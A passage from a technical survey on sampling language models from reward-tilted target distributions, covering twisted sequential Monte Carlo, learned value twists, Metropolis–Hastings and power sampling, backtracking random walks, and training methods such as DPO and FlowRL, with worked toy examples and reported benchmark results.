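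Resampling moves the particles toward this distribution. Ideally, the particles at length h would follow the distribution of h-token prefixes under π*. Each prefix's probability under π* is its base probability times V*/Z(x), so the best twist is the prefix value V*. Multiplying V* by a different constant at each length works equally well, because resampling compares only prefixes of the same length and the constants cancel in Ẑ.

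### The best proposal for the next token

For a given V̂, the average weight of an extended particle is the same under every proposal that can produce all the relevant tokens. It equals N/V̂(old prefix), where N is again the base-model average of V̂ over the next tokens a. Minimizing the variance of the weight therefore means minimizing its mean square, which is proportional to

Σ_a [π_ref(a | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) V̂(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}, a)]² / q(a | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

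With a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that q sums to 1, the solution is q = π_ref × V̂/N, called the twist-induced proposal. Token-by-token guidance uses the same rule, and SMC adds a weight that corrects the guidance. Substituting this q into the formula for w gives N/V̂(old prefix), which does not depend on the token drawn. Computing N requires only a sum over the vocabulary. At the last token, however, an exact proposal would require the reward model to score every candidate. Zhao and colleagues use a learned V̂ there too, then multiply the final weight by exp(r/β)/V̂(x, y), which takes one reward evaluation per particle.

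If V̂ = V*, then N equals V̂(old prefix) and every weight is 1, so Ẑ equals Z exactly, even with one particle. Perfect twists do not guarantee this without the twisted proposal. In the toy case, using the base model as the proposal gives token A a weight of 2.74/3.43 = 0.80 and token B a weight of 1.25.

The rough value head from the previous section assigned 2 to A and 4 to B. Its twist-induced proposal draws A with probability 1.1/2.9 ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.44 under π*. If the sampler can score both completions exactly, the next weight is 2.74/2 = 1.37 after A and 1.07 after B, and the larger weight after A corrects for drawing A too rarely. The relative variance of a one-particle estimate of Z is 1.64 with the base model as the proposal and 0.015 with the twisted proposal.

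The proposal is optimal only when the sampler resamples after every token. If it resamples after blocks of tokens instead, the best proposal tilts each whole block by V̂ at the block's end, which requires summing over all possible blocks. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the token-by-token proposal can also require two forward passes per token, one for the base model and one for the twist.

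### The cost of a poor twist

With any positive twist, Ẑ equals Z on average, but a poor twist increases its variance. The table shows the variance of Ẑ/Z multiplied by the number of particles for the earlier base model, which writes a, b or c with equal probability. Any c makes the final weight zero, and the value head is 10% too high after every a. The rows with resampling are approximations for many particles.

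| Proposal | Resampling | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷⁶ | 10¹⁷⁶¹ |
| Base model | Every token | 50 | 503 | 5,034 |
| Twist-induced | None | 0.25 | 8.7 | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Twist-induced | Every token | 0.45 | 4.5 | 46 |

The twist-induced proposal helps because it never generates c, while the base model generates it a third of the time. Resampling stops the remaining errors from multiplying over long responses, but at 100 tokens it adds more noise than it removes.

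Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ten-token stories from a model with 33 million parameters. They conditioned the base model on a classifier being more than 99% sure that the story was toxic. Finding one such story can take hundreds of thousands of base samples, and plain importance sampling from the base model usually found none. Resampling with learned twists gave accurate estimates of log Z with enough particles. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and adding resampling to it made no visible difference.

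### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train V̂ by matching the twisted targets to the prefix distributions of π*:

L = Σ_h KL(π*(y₁, …, y_h | x) ‖ π_h(y₁, …, y_h | x))

Only two parts of each term depend on V̂: the average of −log V̂ under π*, and log Z_h. The gradient of log Z_h is the average gradient of log V̂ under π_h, so gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

Σ_h ( E_π*[∇ log V̂] − E_{π_h}[∇ log V̂] )

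The first average is over prefixes from the target, called positive samples, and the second is over prefixes from the current twisted model, called negative samples. Training raises V̂ on the positives and lowers it on the negatives until the two distributions agree. With the rough head, 44% of the positives begin with A but only 38% of the negatives do, so V̂(A) rises relative to V̂(B). This direction of KL heavily penalizes a twist that is near zero on prefixes that are common under π*. Zhao and colleagues hope this will keep SMC from discarding good responses early.

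Exact samples of both kinds are hard to get. Exact negatives would require Z_h, a new intractable constant for every length, so Zhao and colleagues approximate them with weighted samples from a proposal. Exact positives are samples from π*, the distribution the twist is supposed to help sample. They are usually approximated by running the current sampler and weighting its finished responses by their true rewards. The same responses can supply both positives and negatives, because only the positive weights use the true reward.

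This circularity is most harmful at the start of training, when V̂ is uninformative. With a yes/no reward, a batch with no successes provides no training signal. If one response in 200,000 succeeds, a batch of 1,000 contains a success only about once in 200 updates. When comparing training methods, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the toxicity threshold with the classifier's probability, which gives every response some weight.

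### Classification and Bellman losses

Density-ratio classification, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022 as SIXO, trains a classifier to tell prefixes of π* (positives) from base-model prefixes (negatives). The best classifier's odds equal a prefix's probability under π* divided by its probability under the base model. This ratio is V*/Z, so the odds can serve as the twist. Sampling negatives from the base model requires no estimate of Z_h, but positives are as hard to obtain as before. SIXO also multiplies the gradient from each positive by 1/(1 + V̂), so a prefix with V̂ = 99 contributes 1% as much as in contrastive learning.

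A soft Bellman loss needs no samples from π*. It trains log V̂ toward log N, where N is the average of V̂ over the next tokens, by penalizing their squared difference. This difference is the logarithm of the weight under the twist-induced proposal, so the loss pushes every weight toward 1. However, information about the reward has to propagate back from the end of the response through every position.

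### Sentiment and infilling

Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" with ten tokens, and the weight was a classifier's probability that the review had one star. In the second, a small story model filled in the 15 tokens before a fixed ten-token ending. The table shows KL divergences for single samples from each proposal q, without particles. FUDGE learns the success probability from base-model continuations. DPG and PPO train a language model directly as the proposal, DPG by minimizing KL(π* ‖ q) and PPO by minimizing KL(q ‖ π*).

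| Method | Sentiment, KL(q ‖ π*) | Sentiment, KL(π* ‖ q) | Infilling, KL(q ‖ π*) | Infilling, KL(π* ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Soft Bellman | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

Contrastive learning did best on sentiment, where it had only approximate positives. Exact positives are easy to get for infilling, because when the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample given the last ten. DPG did best with these, while contrastive learning still had to approximate its negatives. By the rule that correcting a proposal takes roughly exp(KL) samples, the contrastive proposal needs one or two samples for the reviews. At the average divergence for infilling, it needs about 7,000, compared with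 about 130 for DPG. In one example, the contrastive proposal generated "Mia liked to" before an ending that began "others and make them feel safe".

The soft Bellman loss did much better on a gap of only two tokens, where its KL(π* ‖ q) was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for contrastive learning. This is consistent with long responses weakening the loss's signal, although the shorter task also differs in other ways.

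A separate test compared exact and approximate positives using the same number of training samples. On toxic stories, KL(π* ‖ q) for contrastive learning was 2.7 with exact positives and 3.2 with approximate ones. On sentiment, exact positives gave no improvement. All these tests used small models and at most 20 generated tokens, so they provide little evidence about long responses. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) later combined contrastive twists with self-distillation.

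### Mathematical reasoning in whole steps

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025) resample after whole reasoning steps. The twist-induced proposal would need a sum over every possible step, and there are too many to enumerate because each step contains many tokens. They expect that one particle would dominate the weights even if the proposal were approximated, so they draw steps from the base model.

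That choice changes the best intermediate target. Suppose the final weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before the last step, particles follow π_ref × V̂, and afterwards each gets the weight 1/V̂ if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The relative mean square of this weight is

[Σ π_ref V̂] × [Σ π_ref V*/V̂] / Z²

where both sums run over the unfinished solutions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is smallest when V̂ is proportional to √V*. Feng and colleagues apply the same argument backward and get the square root at every step.

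Suppose two equally likely first steps lead to a correct answer 90% and 10% of the time. Twisting by V* splits the particles 90 to 10, and the relative variance of the final weight is 1.0, the same as with no twist. Twisting by √V* splits them 75 to 25 and lowers the variance to 0.6. The weaker step gets more particles than it does under V* because its outcomes vary more relative to their mean. The √V* twist is only locally optimal, since it minimizes the variance of one step at a time.

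Feng and colleagues learn V* with the contrastive loss and use the square root of the learned V* when sampling. The positive examples are correct solutions from rejection sampling, so individual steps need no labels. A weighted vote over the particles then determines the final answer, and the expected total weight of each answer is correct for any positive twist. Human labels for step correctness do little to reduce the variance because, like a grammar mask, they show only whether a correct solution is still possible, not how likely it is. On the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, Feng and colleagues report better solutions and more accurate votes with generators based on Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

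### Iterated learning for diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start from masked text and fill in tokens over many steps, so a partly filled text takes the place of the prefix. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) gives the corresponding ideal twist, the expected final weight under the model's remaining steps. A sampler can estimate it by averaging exp(r/β) over several completions, but each completion adds computation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) trains a network to predict this average in one pass.

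In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem of poor early samples by approaching the target in rounds.

1. Run the current twisted sampler and compute the remaining weight of each trajectory, which is proportional to the ratio of target to proposal probability.
2. Raise the weights to a power τ between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler.
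3. Fit the next twist to the reweighted trajectories by maximum likelihood.

A power of 1/2, for example, turns weights of 1 and 100 into 1 and 10, so single trajectories dominate the fit less. Wang and colleagues prove that an exact update never increases the variance of the remaining weights. For rewards that follow N(0, 1) at β = 0.25, one exact update with τ = 1/2 lowers the weights' relative second moment from 8.9 million to 55. But their text experiments used three rounds with a KL limit of 0.2, and reaching π* in this example under that limit would take seven exact rounds. The network's fitting error can also cancel part of each gain.

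The text experiments rewarded low perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of fluency, plus a grammar score. The comparison method, FK-Steering, is an SMC sampler without learned twists.

| Method | Perplexity | Grammar score | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 104.4 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-48 | 44.1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| FK-Steering, perplexity reward only | 36.7 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| FK-Steering, both rewards | 31.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
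| Iterated twists, both rewards | 29.8 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The main comparison gave FK-Steering only the perplexity reward. Adding the grammar reward closes about 80% of the perplexity gap and 95% of the grammar gap, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the reward rather than the twist. Perplexity under Qwen2.5-1.5B was 9.9 for the learned twists and 11.7 for FK-Steering with both rewards, but the learned twists had a lower grammar score and less variety. The iterated method used 16 particles in each of three rounds to match the 48 trajectories of its competitors, but this count excludes 120 training updates per round.

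None of these scores measures the distance from π*. In the GPT-2 runs, the weight at each resampling stage also depends on the larger of the current and previous reward estimates. The product of these weights is not exp(r/β), so even a perfect sampler would not have drawn from π*.

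## Markov chains and backtracking

The samplers described so far mostly build a response from left to right. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a complete response and revises it repeatedly until it is approximately a sample from π*. The best-known version is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Metropolis and colleagues introduced in 1953 and Hastings generalized in 1970.

### Accepting or rejecting a rewrite

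From the current response y, the algorithm draws a candidate y′ from a proposal q(y′ | y). It moves to y′ with probability

min{1, [π_ref(y′ | x) exp(r(x, y′)/β) q(y | y′)] / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) q(y′ | y)]}

and otherwise keeps y for another step. The formula contains π* only as the ratio π*(y′ | x)/π*(y | x), so Z(x) cancels. If the candidate is a fresh response from the base model, the base probabilities cancel too, and the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β)}.

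Suppose the chain is at response 4 of the toy case, with β = 1, and the base model proposes response 3. The reward would fall from 3 to 2, so the chain accepts with probability e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. It always accepts a proposed move from 3 to 4. If the current response follows π*, a move from 3 to 4 has probability 0.323 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016, and a move from 4 to 3 has probability 0.293 × 0.15 × 0.37 ≈ 0.016. The probabilities of moving in each direction are equal for every pair of responses, so a chain that has reached π* stays there.

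When each proposal is drawn independently of the current state, a standard result bounds the chain's total variation distance from π* after k steps by (1 − 1/C_∞)^k, where C_∞ is the worst-case coverage. In the toy case, C_∞ is 5.86, so 25 steps guarantee a distance below 0.01. Rejection sampling produces an exact sample in 5.9 draws on average, but it requires knowing the highest possible reward.

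Better proposals make the chain converge faster. Zhu and Lu draw candidates from a sampler guided by a value head and use Metropolis–Hastings to correct the remaining error. In the toy case, the rough value head used earlier (2 for token A, 4 for token B), with exact scores at the last token, lowers the largest ratio of target to proposal from 5.86 to 1.16. Each step then cuts the bound on the distance to the target by 86% instead of 17%. Zhu and Lu prove that the number of corrections grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy if the head's one-step errors are at most of order 1/T for a response of T steps.

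### Mixing time

Without a good value head, proposing whole responses fails for long texts, because C_∞ can grow exponentially with length. The usual alternative is to keep the beginning of the current response and rewrite the rest. In the toy case, rewriting response 4 while keeping its first token, A, can produce only response 1 or response 4 again. The chain can reach responses 2 and 3 only by rewriting the first token.

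The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its target from any starting point. Metropolis–Hastings removes Z(x) from the calculation, but the difficulty reappears in the mixing time. In the earlier example of a single secret string, the chain finds the string no faster than random guessing.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, warn that the mixing time can be exponential but report good results with short chains. Their method uses no external reward and targets the power distribution, proportional to π_ref(y | x)^α with α = 4. This is the tilted distribution for the reward log π_ref(y | x) at β = 1/(α − 1) = 1/3, so it favors responses that are likely under the base model.

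Low-temperature sampling raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and renormalizes them at each step. This gives a different distribution from the power distribution, which applies the exponent to the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose the base model writes "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, the power distribution starts with "a" 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely response. Low-temperature sampling starts with "a" only 16% of the time, because the base model gives "b" a 60% chance of being the first token.

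The sampler generates 192 tokens at a time and attempts ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position at temperature 1/α, and accepts or rejects the result. With this proposal, the base probabilities cancel from the acceptance ratio, leaving the product of the per-token normalizers Σ_v π_ref(v | prefix)^α along the new ending, divided by the same product along the old one. In the example, the second-token normalizer is 1 after a and 0.125 after b. The chain therefore accepts a move from ab to ba or bb with probability 0.125 and always accepts the reverse, which raises the share of a from 16% to the correct 61%.

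The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method, here trained on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their formula replaces the sum 1 + 2 + … + K over K blocks with K²/2, which is too low when K is small. For their average answer of 679 tokens, rewriting half the text ten times after each of four blocks brings the total to about 9,200 tokens, or 13 times the answer's length.

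### Where to cut

A uniformly random cut usually falls too late to change the approach. If the model starts a proof by induction at token 10 of 1,000, only one cut in a hundred falls early enough to change that. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), instead cuts mostly where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, a sign that several continuations are plausible. The acceptance ratio includes the probabilities of the cuts, so the target distribution stays the same.

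They tested the idea by rewriting MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 at positions with large entropy jumps and 0.47 at positions with small ones. They also prove that in an idealized tree of solutions, where all paths are about equally likely, the mixing time is proportional to the number of decisions. With uniform cuts, the mixing time is at least of order T/b, where T is the length and b is the position of the first decision.

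On Qwen2.5-7B, the new cuts raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9% on MATH500 and from 66.8% to 68.9% on HumanEval. These gains are consistent with faster mixing but don't measure it. To address slow mixing, *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) instead uses a chain with a small α to explore and periodically swap states with a chain with a large α.

### Sampling or searching

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power samplers do not get close to their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. They found that, in chains of 400 steps, a larger α made the chain stall in regions of high probability and accept almost only moves that raised the probability. This would explain why Karan and Du saw little change in accuracy for α above 2.

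Talwar and colleagues also tested a simple search that extends 16 responses and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for a particle sampler that targets the power distribution and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone. They did not test Karan and Du's chain in this comparison. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu found that their own chain outperformed best-of-n with low-temperature candidates in five of six settings at a matched token budget. The chain's advantage may still come from better search, since neither comparison measures how far the samples' distribution is from the target.

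Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution to see what accurate sampling would achieve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on the particle sampler, from 76.9% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.8% to 41.0% on GPQA. But sampling this distribution more accurately can also give worse results. Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with the particle sampler on MATH500, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, which the power distribution favors because every additional token lowers a response's probability.

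### A walk on the tree of prefixes

The chains above choose their rewrites without any estimate of which prefixes are promising. VGB, the backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, uses a value head for this. It moves on a tree whose root is the empty prefix and whose leaves are the finished responses. Each move adds one token or deletes the last one. At the prefix y₁, …, y_h the weights are

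- V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h) for deleting y_h
- π_ref(a | x, y₁, …, y_h) × V̂(x, y₁, …, y_h, a) for adding token a

VGB divides these weights by their sum to get probabilities. The walk can only make additions at the root and a deletion at a leaf. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 to guarantee convergence.

With the toy case's rough value head, the walk moves from the root to token A with probability 0.38, the same as in token-by-token guidance. At A, the weights are 2 for going back to the root, 0.91 for completing response 1 and 1.83 for completing response 4, so the walk returns from A to the root 42% of the time.

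Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by that prefix's base probability leaves the move probabilities unchanged. Every connection between a prefix and its one-token extension then has the same weight in both directions, namely the extension's base probability times its V̂. In the long run, such a walk visits each point of the tree in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished response has only one connection, so its share is proportional to

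π_ref(y | x) V̂(x, y) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

as long as V̂ equals the true weight there. The long-run proportions among finished responses are therefore exactly those of π*, however wrong the positive values inside the tree are. Errors inside the tree only waste time. In the toy case, the walk spends 27% of its time at finished responses with V̂(A) = 2, but only 8% if the head overestimates A tenfold.

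Backtracking also uses information that arrives late. In the earlier example where V̂ lags one bit behind, VGB deletes the latest bit 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1.

### How many steps

With exact values, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so the walk is equally likely to go up or down. It then takes about H² steps to cover a depth of H tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a similar result when V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V* at every prefix and exact at the leaves. After on the order of

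H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, up to further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, the response is within δ of π* in total variation distance. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished response brings the total to order H³, and making the walk linger at the leaves reduces this to H².

If a step is a whole sentence, VGB has to use rejection sampling, which requires an upper bound on the weights. Zhu and Lu point out that their Metropolis–Hastings method also takes on the order of T³ operations, up to logarithmic factors, but needs no such bound.

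The guarantee is much weaker if V̂/V* and V*/V̂ are only close to 1 on average over prefixes from π*. For all but a fraction δ of responses drawn from π*, VGB's probability of producing the response is at least its probability under π* divided by 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. With H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, that divisor is about 58,000. The theorem also requires on the order of H⁵/δ⁴ steps, or 10¹⁴ in this example before constants. The bound is far from guaranteeing a sample from π*, but it is much better than an exponential loss and doesn't require exact rewards at the leaves.

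### What backtracking achieved in tests

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished response it reaches. This saves time but brings back some bias. In the toy case with the rough head, the first finished response begins with A 41% of the time, compared with 38% for guidance and 44% under π*.

A synthetic test reused the earlier task that forbids the letter c, with trained value heads and lengths of 5 to 10 tokens. VGB had a lower KL divergence from π* than guidance, and its advantage grew with length. When the value head was trained on 10,000 samples, the number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length, but with few samples it could grow much faster.

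The bracket-matching task used a small language model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets, mostly square ones. The prompt consisted of round brackets, which the model rarely completed correctly. The table covers 3,000 completions per method.

| Method | Accuracy | Distinct correct answers | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
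| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Greedy selection was more accurate than VGB and took a third of the steps, but its answers varied little. Guidance produced answers almost as varied as VGB's. If a checker is available, repeating guidance until an answer passes takes about 29 steps per correct answer, compared with about 420 for VGB. The momentum variant, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, looks like the best compromise in this table.

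A second test measured where the opening brackets fell in correct completions of 12 prompts. VGB's average error relative to π* was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for guidance, and it was lower on every prompt. The momentum variant was no better than guidance. Plain rejection sampling from the base model, which is exact, took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, but was faster on two prompts. Exact sampling is still competitive on tasks this short.

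In the third task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reproduced the distribution of list lengths better than guidance did, with an error of 70 against 92, a gap of about two standard errors. Both methods produced about the same mix of data types and share of distinct answers. In an accuracy test on this task, VGB's advantage disappeared when the value head used only the hidden state of the last token instead of an average over all tokens.

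VGB can also run without a trained head. To write text without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues gave every valid prefix a value that depended only on its length. An AI judge rated the results more coherent than those from token-by-token masking.

### Counting and sampling

VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for counting problems. If the base model generates random bits and the reward is 1 for solutions of a logical formula and 0 otherwise, the value of a prefix is the fraction of its completions that are solutions. A value head that estimates this fraction therefore gives an approximate count of the solutions that begin with that prefix.

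Such problems are self-reducible, meaning that fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that approximate counting and approximate sampling are equivalent for these problems. A sampler can count by estimating the share of solutions whose first bit is 0, fixing that bit, and repeating for the remaining bits. The product of these shares is one over the number of solutions. Conversely, a counter can sample by choosing each bit's value with probability proportional to the number of solutions that remain. This is token-by-token guidance, and it amplifies counting errors in the same way. Sinclair and Jerrum added backtracking, which gives accurate samples even when the counts are off by a factor polynomial in the length.

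Hayes and Sinclair refined the walk in 2010 and asked whether any method could use substantially fewer than n² queries for n bits. In June 2026, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that none can, up to logarithmic factors. If the estimates are correct only to within a constant factor, no algorithm that makes o(n²/log² n) queries can always get within a total variation distance of 0.1, even when the estimates for complete strings are exact. If all the estimates are exact, n queries are enough, so imperfect estimates increase the number of queries needed by roughly a factor of n. Particle methods also need about n² queries, but they can make them in about n parallel rounds, while a walk makes them one after another.

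The bound assumes that the target could be almost any distribution. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi show that fewer than n² queries suffice if the target belongs to a known class of at most exp(o(n²)) distributions. They propose this setting as a model of test-time training, which updates a language model's weights while it works on a problem. The updates help only if feedback on one prefix also gives information about others, and restricting the target to a known class is a way to represent that.

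As a rough guide to the size of such a class, P weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16P) distributions. For n = 10,000, this is below exp(n²) only if P is under about nine million, which is closer to the size of a small adapter than a whole language model. The theorem also covers only the number of queries, so searching the class might still take a computer a long time.

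## Training methods that cancel, learn or approximate the constant

The samplers described so far do their extra work every time a user asks for a response. Training does that work once, by adjusting a language model π_θ until its ordinary samples are close to π*. The starting point is the earlier rearrangement of the formula for π*:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so π_θ is normalized by construction. If π_θ satisfies this equation for every response with some constant as the last term, that constant must be β log Z(x). Training methods therefore never divide by Z(x), but they still have to handle the last term. With quantile rewards, its value is known in advance. Other methods cancel it, learn it or replace it with a rough estimate.

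### Subtracting two responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from comparisons in which a person preferred response y_w to response y_l. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of that choice is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred) = σ(β log(π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

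DPO replaces π* with π_θ and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices. In the toy case with four responses and β = 1, people prefer response 4 to response 3 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Their log-ratios under π* are 1.77 and 0.77, which differ by the required 1.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor π*, so that constant remains undetermined when Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO in effect picks the version of the reward for which Z(x) = 1. In the toy case, this means subtracting 1.232 from every reward.

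A more practical gap is that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities in each comparison. Suppose the data compare only responses 3 and 4, which have probabilities 0.323 and 0.293 under π*. A model that gives them 0.032 and 0.029 and puts the other 94% on response 1, the worst, has the same loss. Comparisons that link all the responses would rule this out, but a preference dataset typically has only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

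When data are finite and each pair has a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference in log-ratios grows, and β no longer limits the tilt. Fisch and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinity and that even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability (cited in Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*).

Yang and colleagues also show that the DPO loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In the toy case, training on many comparisons of responses 3 and 4 lowers the loss from 0.693 to at best 0.582, and at that optimum response 3 is still more likely than response 4. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of the two probabilities at the DPO optimum is the same as under π*, which also makes response 3 more likely. The result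 therefore doesn't support their conclusion that DPO and KL-regularized reinforcement learning optimize different objectives in such cases. A developer who wants response 4 to be more likely needs a different target, such as one with a smaller β.

When numerical rewards are available, REBEL uses a squared loss to fit the difference in reward between paired responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that draws both responses from the same model. The loss in this version is twice the variance of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) across responses. It is zero only when that quantity is the same for every response, which makes π_θ equal to π*.

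### Learning the constant as a value

Comparisons are expensive to collect, while ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up, are plentiful. With only one response per prompt there is nothing to subtract. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, therefore train a second network b(x) to predict β log Z(x). Their method, Direct Reward Optimization, minimizes the average of

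[r(x, y) − b(x) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]²

over both networks. If the training data include every response the base model can produce, the only minimum is π_θ = π* and b = β log Z. The two networks can train side by side, with no rule connecting them, because the loss reaches zero only when both are right.

In tests on the UltraFeedback dataset with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, this method outperformed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an earlier method for single ratings. Richemond and colleagues point out that the earlier method assumes one constant for all prompts in a batch.

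### What an error in the constant does to the gradient

For one response, a gradient step on half of this squared loss changes the parameters in the direction

β [r(x, y) − b(x) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

If b(x) is too low by e, every training response contributes an extra βe ∇ log π_θ(y | x). The effect depends on where the responses come from.

If the answers are sampled from the current model, the extra terms average to zero, because probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all rise. The average gradient is proportional to that of KL(π_θ ‖ π*) for any b, so an error in b only adds noise. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that, in reinforcement learning on J, leaving out the constant doesn't change the optimum but can make the gradient very noisy. They interpret the older practice of subtracting the reward of a human-written answer as a one-sample estimate of the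 missing term.

If the responses come from a fixed dataset or an older model, the extra terms don't cancel. A constant that is too low makes the model partly imitate all the responses in the dataset, good and bad, and one that is too high pushes the model away from all of them. In the toy case, response 2 should become less likely because its reward of 1 is below β log Z = 1.232, but with b = 0.75, the first update from base-model samples pushes its probability up.

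### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

Generative flow networks are models trained to build objects step by step with probability proportional to a reward. For a language model, their trajectory-balance loss is

[log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]²

which is the loss of Richemond and colleagues divided by β², with log Z_φ = b/β. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied it to long chains of reasoning, with a three-layer network for log Z_φ that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt. The table compares FlowRL with the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for the Codeforces rating.

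| Model and test | Base | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, six math benchmarks | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, six math benchmarks | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Same model, HumanEval+ | 80.9 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Same model, Codeforces | 887 | 1,403 | 1,314 | 1,549 |

Although FlowRL had higher averages, PPO outscored it on two of the six math benchmarks with the 32B model. An AI judge rated FlowRL's solutions as considerably more varied.

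FlowRL's training target differs from π*. Zhu and colleagues rescale the rewards within each group of eight responses to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which changes the effective temperature from prompt to prompt. They also divide each log-probability by the length of the response to prevent exploding gradients. With this division, a perfect fit makes log(π_θ/π_ref) proportional to length among responses with the same reward. If a correct answer of 1,000 tokens becomes ten times as likely, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens becomes 100 times as likely. The division also makes their setting of β = 1/15 act like 1/15,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens.

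### Does the learned constant help?

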